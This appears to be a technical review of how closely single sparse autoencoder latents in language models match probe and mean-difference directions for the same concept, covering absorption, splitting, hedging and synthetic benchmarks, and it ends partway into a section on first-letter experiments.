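# How closely single sparse autoencoder latents match probe and mean-difference directions for the same concept

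## Finding a direction with labels and without them, and comparing the two

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to the layer in question. The numbers at one token and one layer are the model's activations there. They form a vector, which has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that much of this research uses.

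Much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, starts from the idea that concepts are directions in this space. For example, the further an activation lies along the direction for French, the more strongly French is present at that point. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this the linear representation hypothesis in *A is for Absorption*. On this view, a model can hold far more concepts than it has dimensions because the directions can overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

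There are two common ways to find the direction for a concept such as refusal, harmful intent or sentiment. One is to gather examples with and without the concept and compute a supervised direction from the labels. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels, then search the directions it has learned for one that seems to represent the concept. An SAE is a second network that reconstructs the activations using only a few directions at a time from a large learned set. If both methods found the same direction, a single SAE latent could be used to detect or control the concept. Whether they do depends a good deal on what one compares.

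### Two directions from the same labels

The simplest supervised direction is the mean difference. Average the activations on the examples with the concept, average those on the examples without it, and subtract:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Researchers often build the two groups from pairs. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) make two copies of each multiple-choice question, append the answer that shows some behaviour to one and the opposite or neutral answer to the other, and average the differences in activations over all pairs. Pairing keeps the topic the same in both groups and doesn't change the formula, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

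A probe is a classifier trained on the same activations. Logistic regression fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is as close as possible to 1 on activations $h$ with the concept and to 0 on those without it. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector $w$ is the probe direction.

The two would coincide if the activations within each group scattered equally in all directions. They do not, and the probe corrects for the scatter where the mean difference ignores it. When both groups are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the best possible linear classifier has the direction

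$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

with $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the activations vary inside each group and which entries vary together. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use both the plain mean difference and this corrected version as probes for whether a statement is true. As *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes, the mean difference is the special case of the discriminant in which the covariance is the same in every direction.

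A two-dimensional example shows what the correction does. Suppose the concept moves an activation by 1 along the horizontal axis. An unrelated property, such as text length, varies along the diagonal with variance 8 in both groups, and there is background noise of variance 1 in every direction. The mean difference points along the horizontal axis, but projections onto that axis also include half of the diagonal variance, so the groups lie 1 apart with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the direction (5, −4), which slopes away from the diagonal. Along this direction the groups lie only 0.78 apart, but the standard deviation falls to 1.05, so the ratio of gap to standard deviation rises from 0.45 to 0.75. The better classifier therefore points 39 degrees away from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Marks and Tegmark give a similar illustration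 for truth and a second, overlapping property.

One can also go back the other way. The total covariance of the activations is $\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^{\top}$, where $\pi$ is the share of examples with the concept, so multiplying it by the discriminant gives

$$\Sigma_h\, \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu\right)\Delta\mu,$$

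a multiple of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker take the underlying distinction from Haufe and colleagues, who worked on brain imaging and called the classifier's weights the filter and the direction along which the data actually change the pattern. A filter is good for reading a signal off noisy data. A pattern describes what the signal looks like.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested the distinction on image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts, such as a timestamp or a change of brightness, into images and used pairs with and without the concept to get a true direction for comparison. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three datasets, the pattern lay closer to the true direction and the filter separated the classes better. Using paired images to define the true direction somewhat favors the mean difference, but the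 result matches what the algebra predicts.

Sadeghi and Becker computed a family of directions, $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The family runs from a corrected probe at small $\lambda$ to the mean difference at large $\lambda$. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. The best probes reached 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. The mean-difference end of the family was better for steering, which means adding the direction to the activations to change the output. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' preference for the true answer only 21–64% as far as the mean difference did when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

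For sentiment, a probe-like direction steered 22–54% as strongly as the mean difference when Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on the same texts that they steered. Without this control, the figure was 76–100%, which had made sentiment look like an exception. The same control raised the figure for truthfulness in Gemma to 130%, mainly because the mean difference became weaker there. The sizes of these gaps are therefore less certain than the overall pattern that the mean difference usually steers more strongly.

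A concept also doesn't have a unique probe direction. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, as is usual, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and many different logistic probes can often separate the training data perfectly. Penalizing large weights makes the solution unique, but the probe's direction then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. Many researchers also rescale every entry of the activation to the same standard deviation before fitting the probe. They then have to divide each fitted weight by that entry's original standard deviation before measuring the angle between the probe and a direction in the original space.

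*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) makes that conversion and then measures how closely each kind of direction agrees when computed separately from two halves of the data. For one model, on English text read at the last token, the cosine between the halves was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for probe weights. For a second model, it was 0.877 and 0.676. The comparison used a fixed penalty and did not choose layers for probe stability, so a better-tuned probe might do better. Still, this instability limits how closely an SAE latent can be expected to match a probe. If two probes are each a common direction plus independent noise, and their cosine is 0.516, a latent lying exactly on the common direction would have a cosine of only about 0.72 with either of them.

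### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs came to wide notice through Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who worked at the AI company Anthropic and applied one to a transformer with a single layer. The network has two halves. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of non-negative numbers $f$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the activation:

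$$f(h) = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(h) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ belongs to one latent. A latent has an encoder direction (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which is used to compute how strongly the latent fires on an activation, and a decoder direction $d_i$ (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The learned directions together form the dictionary, and their number is its width. Widths are much larger than the number of activation dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, a width of 16,384 is small.

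With so many directions on offer, good reconstruction alone would be easy and would mean little. Training therefore minimises two things at once, in a loss that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write (leaving aside an auxiliary term) as

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \beta\, S(f(h))$$

where $S$ penalises codes that use many latents and $\beta$ sets how much this counts. The average number of latents active on one token is the SAE's L0. In one of the dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues study, about 59 latents out of some 16,000 are active on a typical token. Nothing in the loss mentions refusal or sentiment. A latent for a concept appears only if it helps to rebuild ordinary text cheaply.

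The function $\phi$ sets weak readings to zero. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the JumpReLU, which leaves readings above a threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Each latent has its own learned threshold. A toy case in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows why a threshold above zero helps. When a concept is absent, other overlapping directions produce readings scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the readings centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A unit that fires on every positive reading would fire on half of the examples without the concept. A threshold at 1 reduces that to about 16% and misses about 2% of the examples with the concept. A latent therefore has a built-in cut-off, which training sets for reconstruction and sparsity without using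 labels.

### Encoder with probe, decoder with mean difference

Each latent has two directions, so a comparison with a supervised direction has to use the right one. The encoder direction, like a probe, is used to detect whether the latent's own direction is present in a single activation that also contains dozens of others. It does this best when it is tilted away from the directions that interfere, as the discriminant is.

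The decoder direction, by contrast, is the vector that best reconstructs the activations when added whenever the latent fires. Pahde and colleagues define their pattern as the solution to the same kind of problem, with the label in place of the latent's activation, and show that for yes-or-no labels this solution is the difference of the means, $\Delta\mu$. The least-squares decoder direction would also be $\Delta\mu$ if the latent fired at strength 1 on every example with the concept and nowhere else, and no other latent's average activation differed between examples with and without the concept.

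In a replication of Anthropic's work, quoted in a comment under the forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the researcher Neel Nanda found a median cosine of only 0.5 between the encoder and decoder directions of the same latent, and gave the explanation above. (The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) The cosine between a decoder direction and a probe is therefore likely to be mediocre even when the latent tracks the concept perfectly. Comparing the probe with the encoder direction instead removes only part of the problem, because an encoder learns to correct for interference in general text, while a probe corrects for the scatter in one labelled dataset.

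### The mean difference as a sum over latents

There is an exact relation between the mean difference and the dictionary. Write $e(h)$ for the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Then every activation is

$$h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + e(h).$$

Average this over the examples with the concept, average it over those without, and subtract. The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancels, leaving

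$$\Delta\mu = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, d_i + \Delta e,$$

where $\Delta f_i$ is the change in latent $i$'s mean activation between the groups and $\Delta e$ the change in the mean error. The identity involves no approximation and holds for any SAE on any data, good or bad; a poor SAE simply has a large error term.

A single latent can therefore match the mean difference only if its own term dominates the sum, or if the other terms happen to cancel or point the same way. The first condition is hard to meet when many latents change. If the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and there is no reconstruction error, then four latents that change equally each have a cosine of 0.5 with the mean difference, and 25 each have a cosine of 0.2. Many small changes can also outweigh one large change. Under the same assumptions, a latent that changes by 3 alongside a hundred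 that change by 0.5 has a cosine of 0.51, although its term is six times larger than any other.

Some of the surplus terms come from the labels. A set of harmful requests differs from a set of harmless ones in topic, tone and vocabulary as well as in harm, and the mean difference includes all of these differences. Other surplus terms come from the dictionary, through splitting (several latents share one concept), absorption (a general latent does not activate where a more specific one includes its direction) and hedging (a latent in too narrow a dictionary mixes in correlated concepts).

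Mayne and colleagues computed a mean difference for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 prompt pairs in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the behaviour. About half of the non-zero terms in the sum were therefore negative, and the direction largely reflected latents that fired less when the behaviour was present. No single latent can express that, because latent activations are never negative.

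The same experiments show why feeding $\Delta\mu$ itself into the encoder does not work. The mean difference is much shorter than a normal activation, and the subtraction has removed the components that all text shares, which the encoder's bias compensates for. When Mayne and colleagues tried it, the most active latent had a value of 95.04, but a vector of zeros gave 89.06 for the same latent, so almost all of the activation came from the encoder's bias. Scaling the vector up did not help because it does not restore the shared components. They propose instead to run the SAE on the activations of each group and subtract the resulting codes, which gives exactly the $\Delta f_i$ of the identity.

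### Choosing the latent

Before anyone can ask how well a latent matches a concept, someone has to pick the latent, and researchers use different matching rules.

One way to match a latent to a supervised direction is to choose the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it. Chanin and colleagues trained one probe for each of the 26 possible first letters of a word, then chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, had a clearly higher similarity than the rest.

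Another rule picks the latent whose mean activation differs most between the groups, meaning the one with the largest $|\Delta f_i|$. If all decoder directions have the same length, this latent contributes the largest single term of the identity. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) choose latents for their SAE-based probes this way in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They note that latents fire on different scales, so the rule can favour one that fires strongly everywhere over a weaker one that separates the groups better. This does little harm in their probes, which keep 1,024 latents. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose procedure they follow, found that correcting for scale helped when fewer than 32 latents were kept, and using a single latent is the extreme case of keeping few.

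The last common rule picks the latent that works best as a classifier by itself. This is k-sparse probing, which limits a linear classifier to k latents, with k set to 1. Chanin and colleagues found that it gave similar results to the encoder cosine in the first-letter task, which is reassuring for a concept as clearly defined as a first letter.

For vaguer concepts, the rules can select different latents. For example, one latent might be active on almost all text, averaging 40 with the concept and 34 without it, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. Its mean activation differs by 6, but it barely separates the groups. A second latent might fire at 3 on nine in ten examples with the concept and on no others. Its mean differs by only 2.7, so the activation rule would select the first latent, even though the second classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly.

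The cosine rule can also make a latent look relevant to a concept when its activations have almost nothing to do with that concept, as Mayne and colleagues found in real data. One latent in their dictionary fired strongly on the prompts without corrigibility, so the mean difference pointed away from it. A second latent pointed in nearly the opposite direction to the first, with a cosine of −0.82, so the mean difference had a strong positive component along it, even though this second latent rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

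### Direction, examples and effect

Researchers mean different things when they say that a latent matches a supervised direction. In the narrowest, geometric sense, they mean that the two vectors have a high cosine similarity.

In a looser sense, a latent and a probe match if they flag the same examples. Precision is the share of flagged examples that have the concept, recall is the share of examples with the concept that are flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. All three require a cut-off, whereas AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked. The choice of measure can make a latent look better or worse, because a latent scores exactly zero on most text. A latent that fires on 60% of the examples with the concept and on none of the others has perfect precision, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. Its AUROC is 0.8, because the 40% it misses tie at zero with all the examples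 that lack the concept. A probe can still rank those examples because it doesn't set their scores to zero.

The cosine between two directions $u$ and $v$ does not determine how closely their scores move together across examples, because that depends on $u^{\top}\Sigma_h v$, which includes the covariance $\Sigma_h$. In the two-dimensional example above, the mean difference and the probe have a cosine of 0.78, but their scores correlate at only 0.60 within each group. With a different covariance, the correlation can exceed the cosine.

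Finally, two directions can match by having the same effect when added to the activations. The relevant latent direction for this test is the decoder direction, and *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares decoder directions with mean differences as steering vectors. A fair test also has to control for strength, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model unequally. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at an equal change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. Within that limit, they could apply their probe-like directions at 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength of the mean difference, but this did not make up for the directions' low cosine similarity to it (0.25–0.46).

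Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction's cosine with the mean difference predicts how well it steers. If only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour, a direction's effect should equal that cosine times the strength that the limit allows. Over 14 directions for each of six combinations of model and concept, the predicted and measured curves always correlated at 0.91 or better. The predicted levels were less accurate. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, intermediate directions steered better than predicted, so something at right angles to the mean difference was helping. They did not test SAE latents, but the result gives some reason to expect that a decoder direction with a low cosine to the mean difference will also steer less.

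A cosine also needs a reference point, because in high dimensions nearly all pairs of vectors are close to perpendicular. Between random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. But the best-matching latent is selected from many, and the largest cosine among 16,384 random directions is about 0.08. A best match of 0.3 is therefore far above what random directions would produce, though it still leaves 91% of the supervised direction's squared length unaccounted for. A latent with no connection to the concept can easily exceed 0.08, because the directions in real dictionaries are not random, as the pair of latents at −0.82 shows, and they concentrate in the parts of the space where activations vary most.

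## Synthetic data in which the true directions are known

Nobody knows for certain which directions a real language model uses, so when a latent and a probe disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. In synthetic data, the true directions are known because a researcher chooses them. The researcher also decides how often each direction is present, adds up the ones that are present to make an artificial activation, and trains an SAE on millions of these activations. The researcher can then compare each latent with the true directions. Every concept in this data is a linear direction by construction, so if the SAE fails to recover one, the reason can't be that the concept isn't a direction.

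### Absorption in a toy with four concepts

Chanin and colleagues built synthetic activations from four concepts, each represented by a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, with the four directions at right angles to one another. One concept was present in 25% of the activations and the other three in 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations, with a small penalty on the sum of the latents' activations (an L1 penalty). When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent per concept.

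Then they changed one thing. One of the rarer concepts now occurred only together with the common one, though still in 5% of activations overall. The two concepts then form a hierarchy, in which the parent is present whenever the child is. An example from real text is the word "short", which always starts with S. Write $p$ for the parent's direction and $c$ for the child's. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated concepts, but for the pair it learned this:

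| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $p - c$ | $p$ | the parent without the child |
| Child latent | $c$ | $p + c$ | the parent with the child |

When the child feature is present, its contribution to the parent latent's encoder cancels the parent feature's, so the parent latent does not activate. In this pattern, called absorption, the child latent supplies both directions, and the reconstruction is as good as before.

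The SAE learns this because it is cheaper. To prove it, Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent has encoder $p - \delta c$ and decoder $p$, and the child latent has encoder $c$ and decoder $c + \delta p$. On an activation $p + c$, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, so the decoder returns

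$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so only the penalty differs. The two latents' activations sum to $2 - \delta$ when both concepts are present and to 1 when the parent is alone. These cases occur 5% and 20% of the time in the toy example, so the average total activation is $0.05(2-\delta) + 0.20$, which falls from 0.30 without absorption ($\delta = 0$) to 0.25 with full absorption ($\delta = 1$).

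The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow to a length of $\sqrt{2}$, but many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1. The parent latent has the same problem when the length is fixed. The child latent then has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1, and the average falls only to about 0.27, but it still decreases over the whole range from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$.

Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. A BatchTopK SAE has none and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, an average of $k$ per input. Chanin and colleagues trained one with $k = 2$ on twelve concepts, two of them in a hierarchy, and found the same pattern. Absorption frees one more latent to reconstruct something else.

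### A cosine of 0.98 with a fifth of the examples missing

It is easy to work out what a supervised direction would look like in this toy. The figures that follow are derivations from the set-up, not measurements that Chanin and colleagues report. Of the activations with the parent, a fifth also have the child (0.05 out of 0.25), and no activation without the parent has it. The two unrelated concepts are equally common in both groups and cancel. The mean difference for the parent is therefore

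$$\Delta\mu = p + 0.2\,c,$$

and its cosine with the parent latent's decoder direction is $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or about 0.98. But the latent is silent on the fifth of the examples that have the child, so its recall is only 0.8.

Anyone who compared only these two directions would conclude that the latent and the mean difference were practically the same. Training a logistic probe would not change that conclusion. With a very weak penalty on its weights, the probe approaches the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin, which in this toy example is $p$. Its cosine with the latent's decoder direction would be 1.

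The encoder direction, $p - c$, shows the absorption more clearly: its cosine is 0.55 with the mean difference and 0.71 with the probe. In a real SAE this would be only weak evidence of absorption, because a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ even without it.

The child latent's decoder direction, $p + c$, also has a surprisingly high cosine of 0.83 with the parent's mean difference, although the latent fires on only one in five of the parent's examples. Choosing the latent with the highest cosine would still pick the right one here, but the cosine would be a poor indicator of how many of the parent's examples a latent fires on.

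With more children, the cosine becomes even less informative. Suppose that a share $q$ of the parent's examples contain one of $m$ equally common children, and that the SAE absorbs the parent into all of them. The parent latent then has

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + q^2/m}}, \qquad \text{recall} = 1 - q.$$

If half of the examples contain one of ten children, the cosine is 0.99 but the recall is only 0.5. Each child's direction contributes little to the mean difference, but the missed examples from all ten children together make up half of the examples. A first letter is this kind of parent, because every word that starts with it is a possible child.

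Absorption is often partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent latent sometimes still fired alongside the child latent. With parent and child both at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 and the child latent at 1.27. With the parent at 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. These values fit a child decoder direction that contains 0.78 parts parent to one part child. The child latent would then supply a parent strength of 0.78, and the parent latent would add whatever is missing. In another variant, 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone. Whether such weak activations count as misses depends on the cut-off, so under partial absorption the same latent's measured recall can be anything from perfect to poor.

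### Splitting

Absorption leaves a latent for the general concept that fails to fire on some examples of it, while splitting may leave no general latent at all. A narrow SAE might have one latent for mathematics where a wider one has separate latents for algebra, geometry and so on. Chanin and colleagues do not consider splitting a problem in itself, because a person can recognise the parts and combine them. They treat absorption as a harmful form of splitting, in which the exceptions to the general latent look arbitrary.

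Splitting does lower the cosine. Suppose that a concept has $n$ parts, that each example with the concept contains exactly one of them, and that all are equally common. The mean difference is then proportional to the sum of the parts' directions. If these are at right angles, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the whole. Parts of one concept usually have something in common, however. If every pair has a cosine of $r$, simple algebra gives

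$$\cos = \frac{1 + (n-1)r}{\sqrt{n\,(1 + (n-1)r)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}}.$$

For four parts and $r = 0.3$, the cosine is about 0.69. As the number of parts grows, the cosine falls towards $\sqrt{r}$, while recall falls as $1/n$. With a hundred parts at $r = 0.3$, each latent would still have a cosine of 0.55 with the mean difference but would fire on only one example in a hundred.

The parts may also differ in how common they are. If one part covers 70% of the examples and three others cover 10% each, all at right angles, the latent for the largest part has a cosine of 0.97 and a recall of 0.7. Absorption gives similar numbers, so one has to look at the latents that fire on the missed examples to tell the two apart. Their decoder directions contain the parent latent's direction in the toy example of absorption, but not in this example. The distinction is less clear when the parts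 share a component, because each part's latent then contains some of the general direction.

### Hedging

Splitting and absorption both require an SAE with enough latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when there are too few. They trained an SAE with a single latent on data containing two concepts with orthogonal directions. When the concepts were independent, the latent matched the more common one exactly. When one concept was a child of the other, present in a fifth of the parent's examples and nowhere else, the latent became a mixture of the two, with the child at about a quarter of the parent's weight in both the encoder and the decoder.

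Here the cause is the reconstruction error. A latent with direction $p$ leaves out the child in the 5% of activations that contain it, for a mean squared error of 0.05. By mixing in some of the child, the latent gets slightly too much of it on most examples and less far from enough on the others. For a latent that uses the same direction of length 1 to read and to write, and no biases, one can calculate the best compromise. It is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products between the two concepts' strengths,

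$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix},$$

which points along $p + 0.24\,c$ and reduces the error to 0.038. The calculated weight of 0.24 agrees well with the quarter that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso observed. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't remove the mixture, because the child never occurs without the parent, and including it doesn't make the latent fire any more often.

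The hedged latent fires on every example with the parent, and its direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the parent's true direction but above 0.999 with the mean difference, $p + 0.2\,c$. A latent with exactly the right direction would have a cosine of only 0.98 with the mean difference. The hedged latent matches it better because both include some of the correlated concept. Close agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either has isolated the concept.

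The same holds for looser correlations. The mean difference contains a second concept in an amount equal to its frequency among examples with the main concept minus its frequency among the others, so the amount is negative if the second concept is less common alongside the main one. In the single-latent toy models, hedging produced components with the same signs. When the second concept was present in 20% of the main concept's examples and 10% of the others, the latent gained a positive component of it under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a stronger one. When the two frequencies were swapped, the latent gained a negative component that the penalty could not remove. However, hedging depends on correlations in the SAE's training text, while the mean difference depends on those in the labelled examples. If a researcher balances the labelled set so that the second concept is equally common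 in both groups, the mean difference no longer contains it, but the latent still does.

Adding a second latent completely fixed both of these loosely correlated cases. For a hierarchy, however, a second latent leads to absorption, so widening an SAE tends to replace hedging with absorption. Hedging distorts both the encoder and decoder of a latent, whereas absorption leaves the parent's decoder intact, turns its encoder away from the child's direction, and adds the parent's direction to the child's decoder.

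Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used this difference to look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would explain. The movement was largest at widths of 4,096 and below, and was still above zero at 65,536. In a separate run with one added latent, the new latent fired on stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to stylesheets, which is the kind of parent-child pair expected from the toy models.

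### Too few latents active at once

An SAE can also have too few active latents even when its dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made activations from five concepts with orthogonal directions. Each concept was present 40% of the time, so two were active on average, and one was positively correlated with all the others. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from this correct solution. The latents for the other four concepts still moved away from their correct directions, and each picked up a positive component of the correlated concept's direction. When the correlations were negative, the latents picked up negative components instead.

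In a larger toy model, with 50 concepts and 11 active on average, they compared an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with one given the true directions at the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the one with the true directions had 4.88. They also prove that below the right L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it whatever the starting point. This undermines the common practice of judging SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve, because a perfect dictionary would have the higher error when L0 is too low.

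Setting L0 too high did less harm than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was mixed. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training recovered the true directions, but one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 did not fully recover them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that a mixed latent is worse for steering than its cosine may suggest, because it pushes along many correlated concepts at once and along the negatives of others. The negative of a concept's direction may not correspond to anything the model represents.

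They propose a rough test for real models, where the right L0 is unknown. Mixed latents share components, so their decoder directions overlap more. In the toy setting, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at an L0 of roughly 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The minimum can be broad and flat, so the test is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one.

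### A larger benchmark

Experiments with a handful of orthogonal directions can show a mechanism clearly, but not how much damage all the mechanisms do together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore built a synthetic dataset with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The directions overlap, and the average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Of the concepts, 10,880 belong to hierarchies and others are merely correlated. About 34 are active at a time. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

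The benchmark scores geometry and detection separately. For geometry, it pairs latents with true directions one to one to maximize total similarity, then averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. For detection, it finds the true direction closest to each latent's decoder direction and calculates the latent's F1 as a classifier for the corresponding concept.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. The best average F1 across latents was about 0.88, while logistic probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.974. The comparison isn't exact, because the two averages may cover different concepts, and because a latent counts as firing at any value above zero while a probe's cut-off is fitted to the labels. But the dataset contains only linear directions, and supervised probes detect them almost perfectly, so the gap must come from how SAEs encode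 the data and how they are trained. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, and no setting gave both high recall and high precision.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each concept more variable, the cosines between decoder directions and true directions improved for every kind of SAE, but the latents became worse classifiers, with lower F1 scores. Absorption isn't needed to explain this difference, because occasional strong activations make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other directions.

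### Proposed remedies

If a narrow SAE hedges and a wide one absorbs, a natural idea is to train both at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs nested inside one another. The first $m_1$ latents alone must reconstruct the activation, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary, and the training loss is the sum of the errors at all levels. This penalizes absorption, because when a general latent in an inner level doesn't fire on examples covered by a child latent further out, the inner level can't use that child and its reconstruction error rises.

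In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs had the best cosines and the best F1, including the 0.88 figure, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Their advantage shrank at low L0, apparently because many latents never fired. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso argue that Matryoshka SAEs also reduce absorption but increase hedging, because an inner level is in effect a very narrow SAE.

Their own variant gives each level a weight, which is meant to make absorption and hedging cancel. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive amount. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, weighting the inner level at 0.25 relative to the full SAE gave nearly perfect latents. When the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's examples, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise, a weight of 0.17, left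 slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one.

They also trained SAEs with five levels on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level a fixed multiple of the weight of the next larger one. The SAE with a multiple of 0.75 did better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE at classifying with few latents, at avoiding splitting, and in a test of whether switching off the latents for one class leaves probes for the other classes intact. Higher multiples worked better in a related test, which removes an unwanted concept from a biased probe. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso could not explain the disagreement.

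A different proposal changes the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents from the activation at once. *Matching pursuit*, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies to SAEs, picks the latent with the largest projection, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. In *SynthSAEBench*, this gave the best reconstruction of all five methods but poor cosines and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same number of directions into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved while the latents moved further from the true directions. They attribute this to the more flexible encoder exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

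Matryoshka training has so far performed best on the measures that matter for matching a latent to a concept. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that although nesting keeps the early latents general, it doesn't guarantee that the same useful ones appear in every training run or at every level of sparsity.

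## The first letter of a word

The first letter of a word can be labeled without dispute, because anyone can read it off the spelling. It also has the kind of hierarchy that produced absorption in the toy models. Chanin and colleagues used first letters to test the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Most later measurements of absorption in language models repeat their test.

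### Probes and latents for 26 letters

Gemma receives each token as a single unit, without its letters, so it can name the first letter only if it has learned the spelling. Chanin and colleagues prompt the model with a few words and their first letters, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, followed by a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter is left blank. They record the residual stream at the new word, not at the end of the prompt where the model answers. Every word is a single token of English letters, with or without a leading space. They use 80% of the tokens for training and 20% for testing. Gemma names the first letter well for both short and long tokens, so gaps in its spelling can't explain why a latent misses many tokens.

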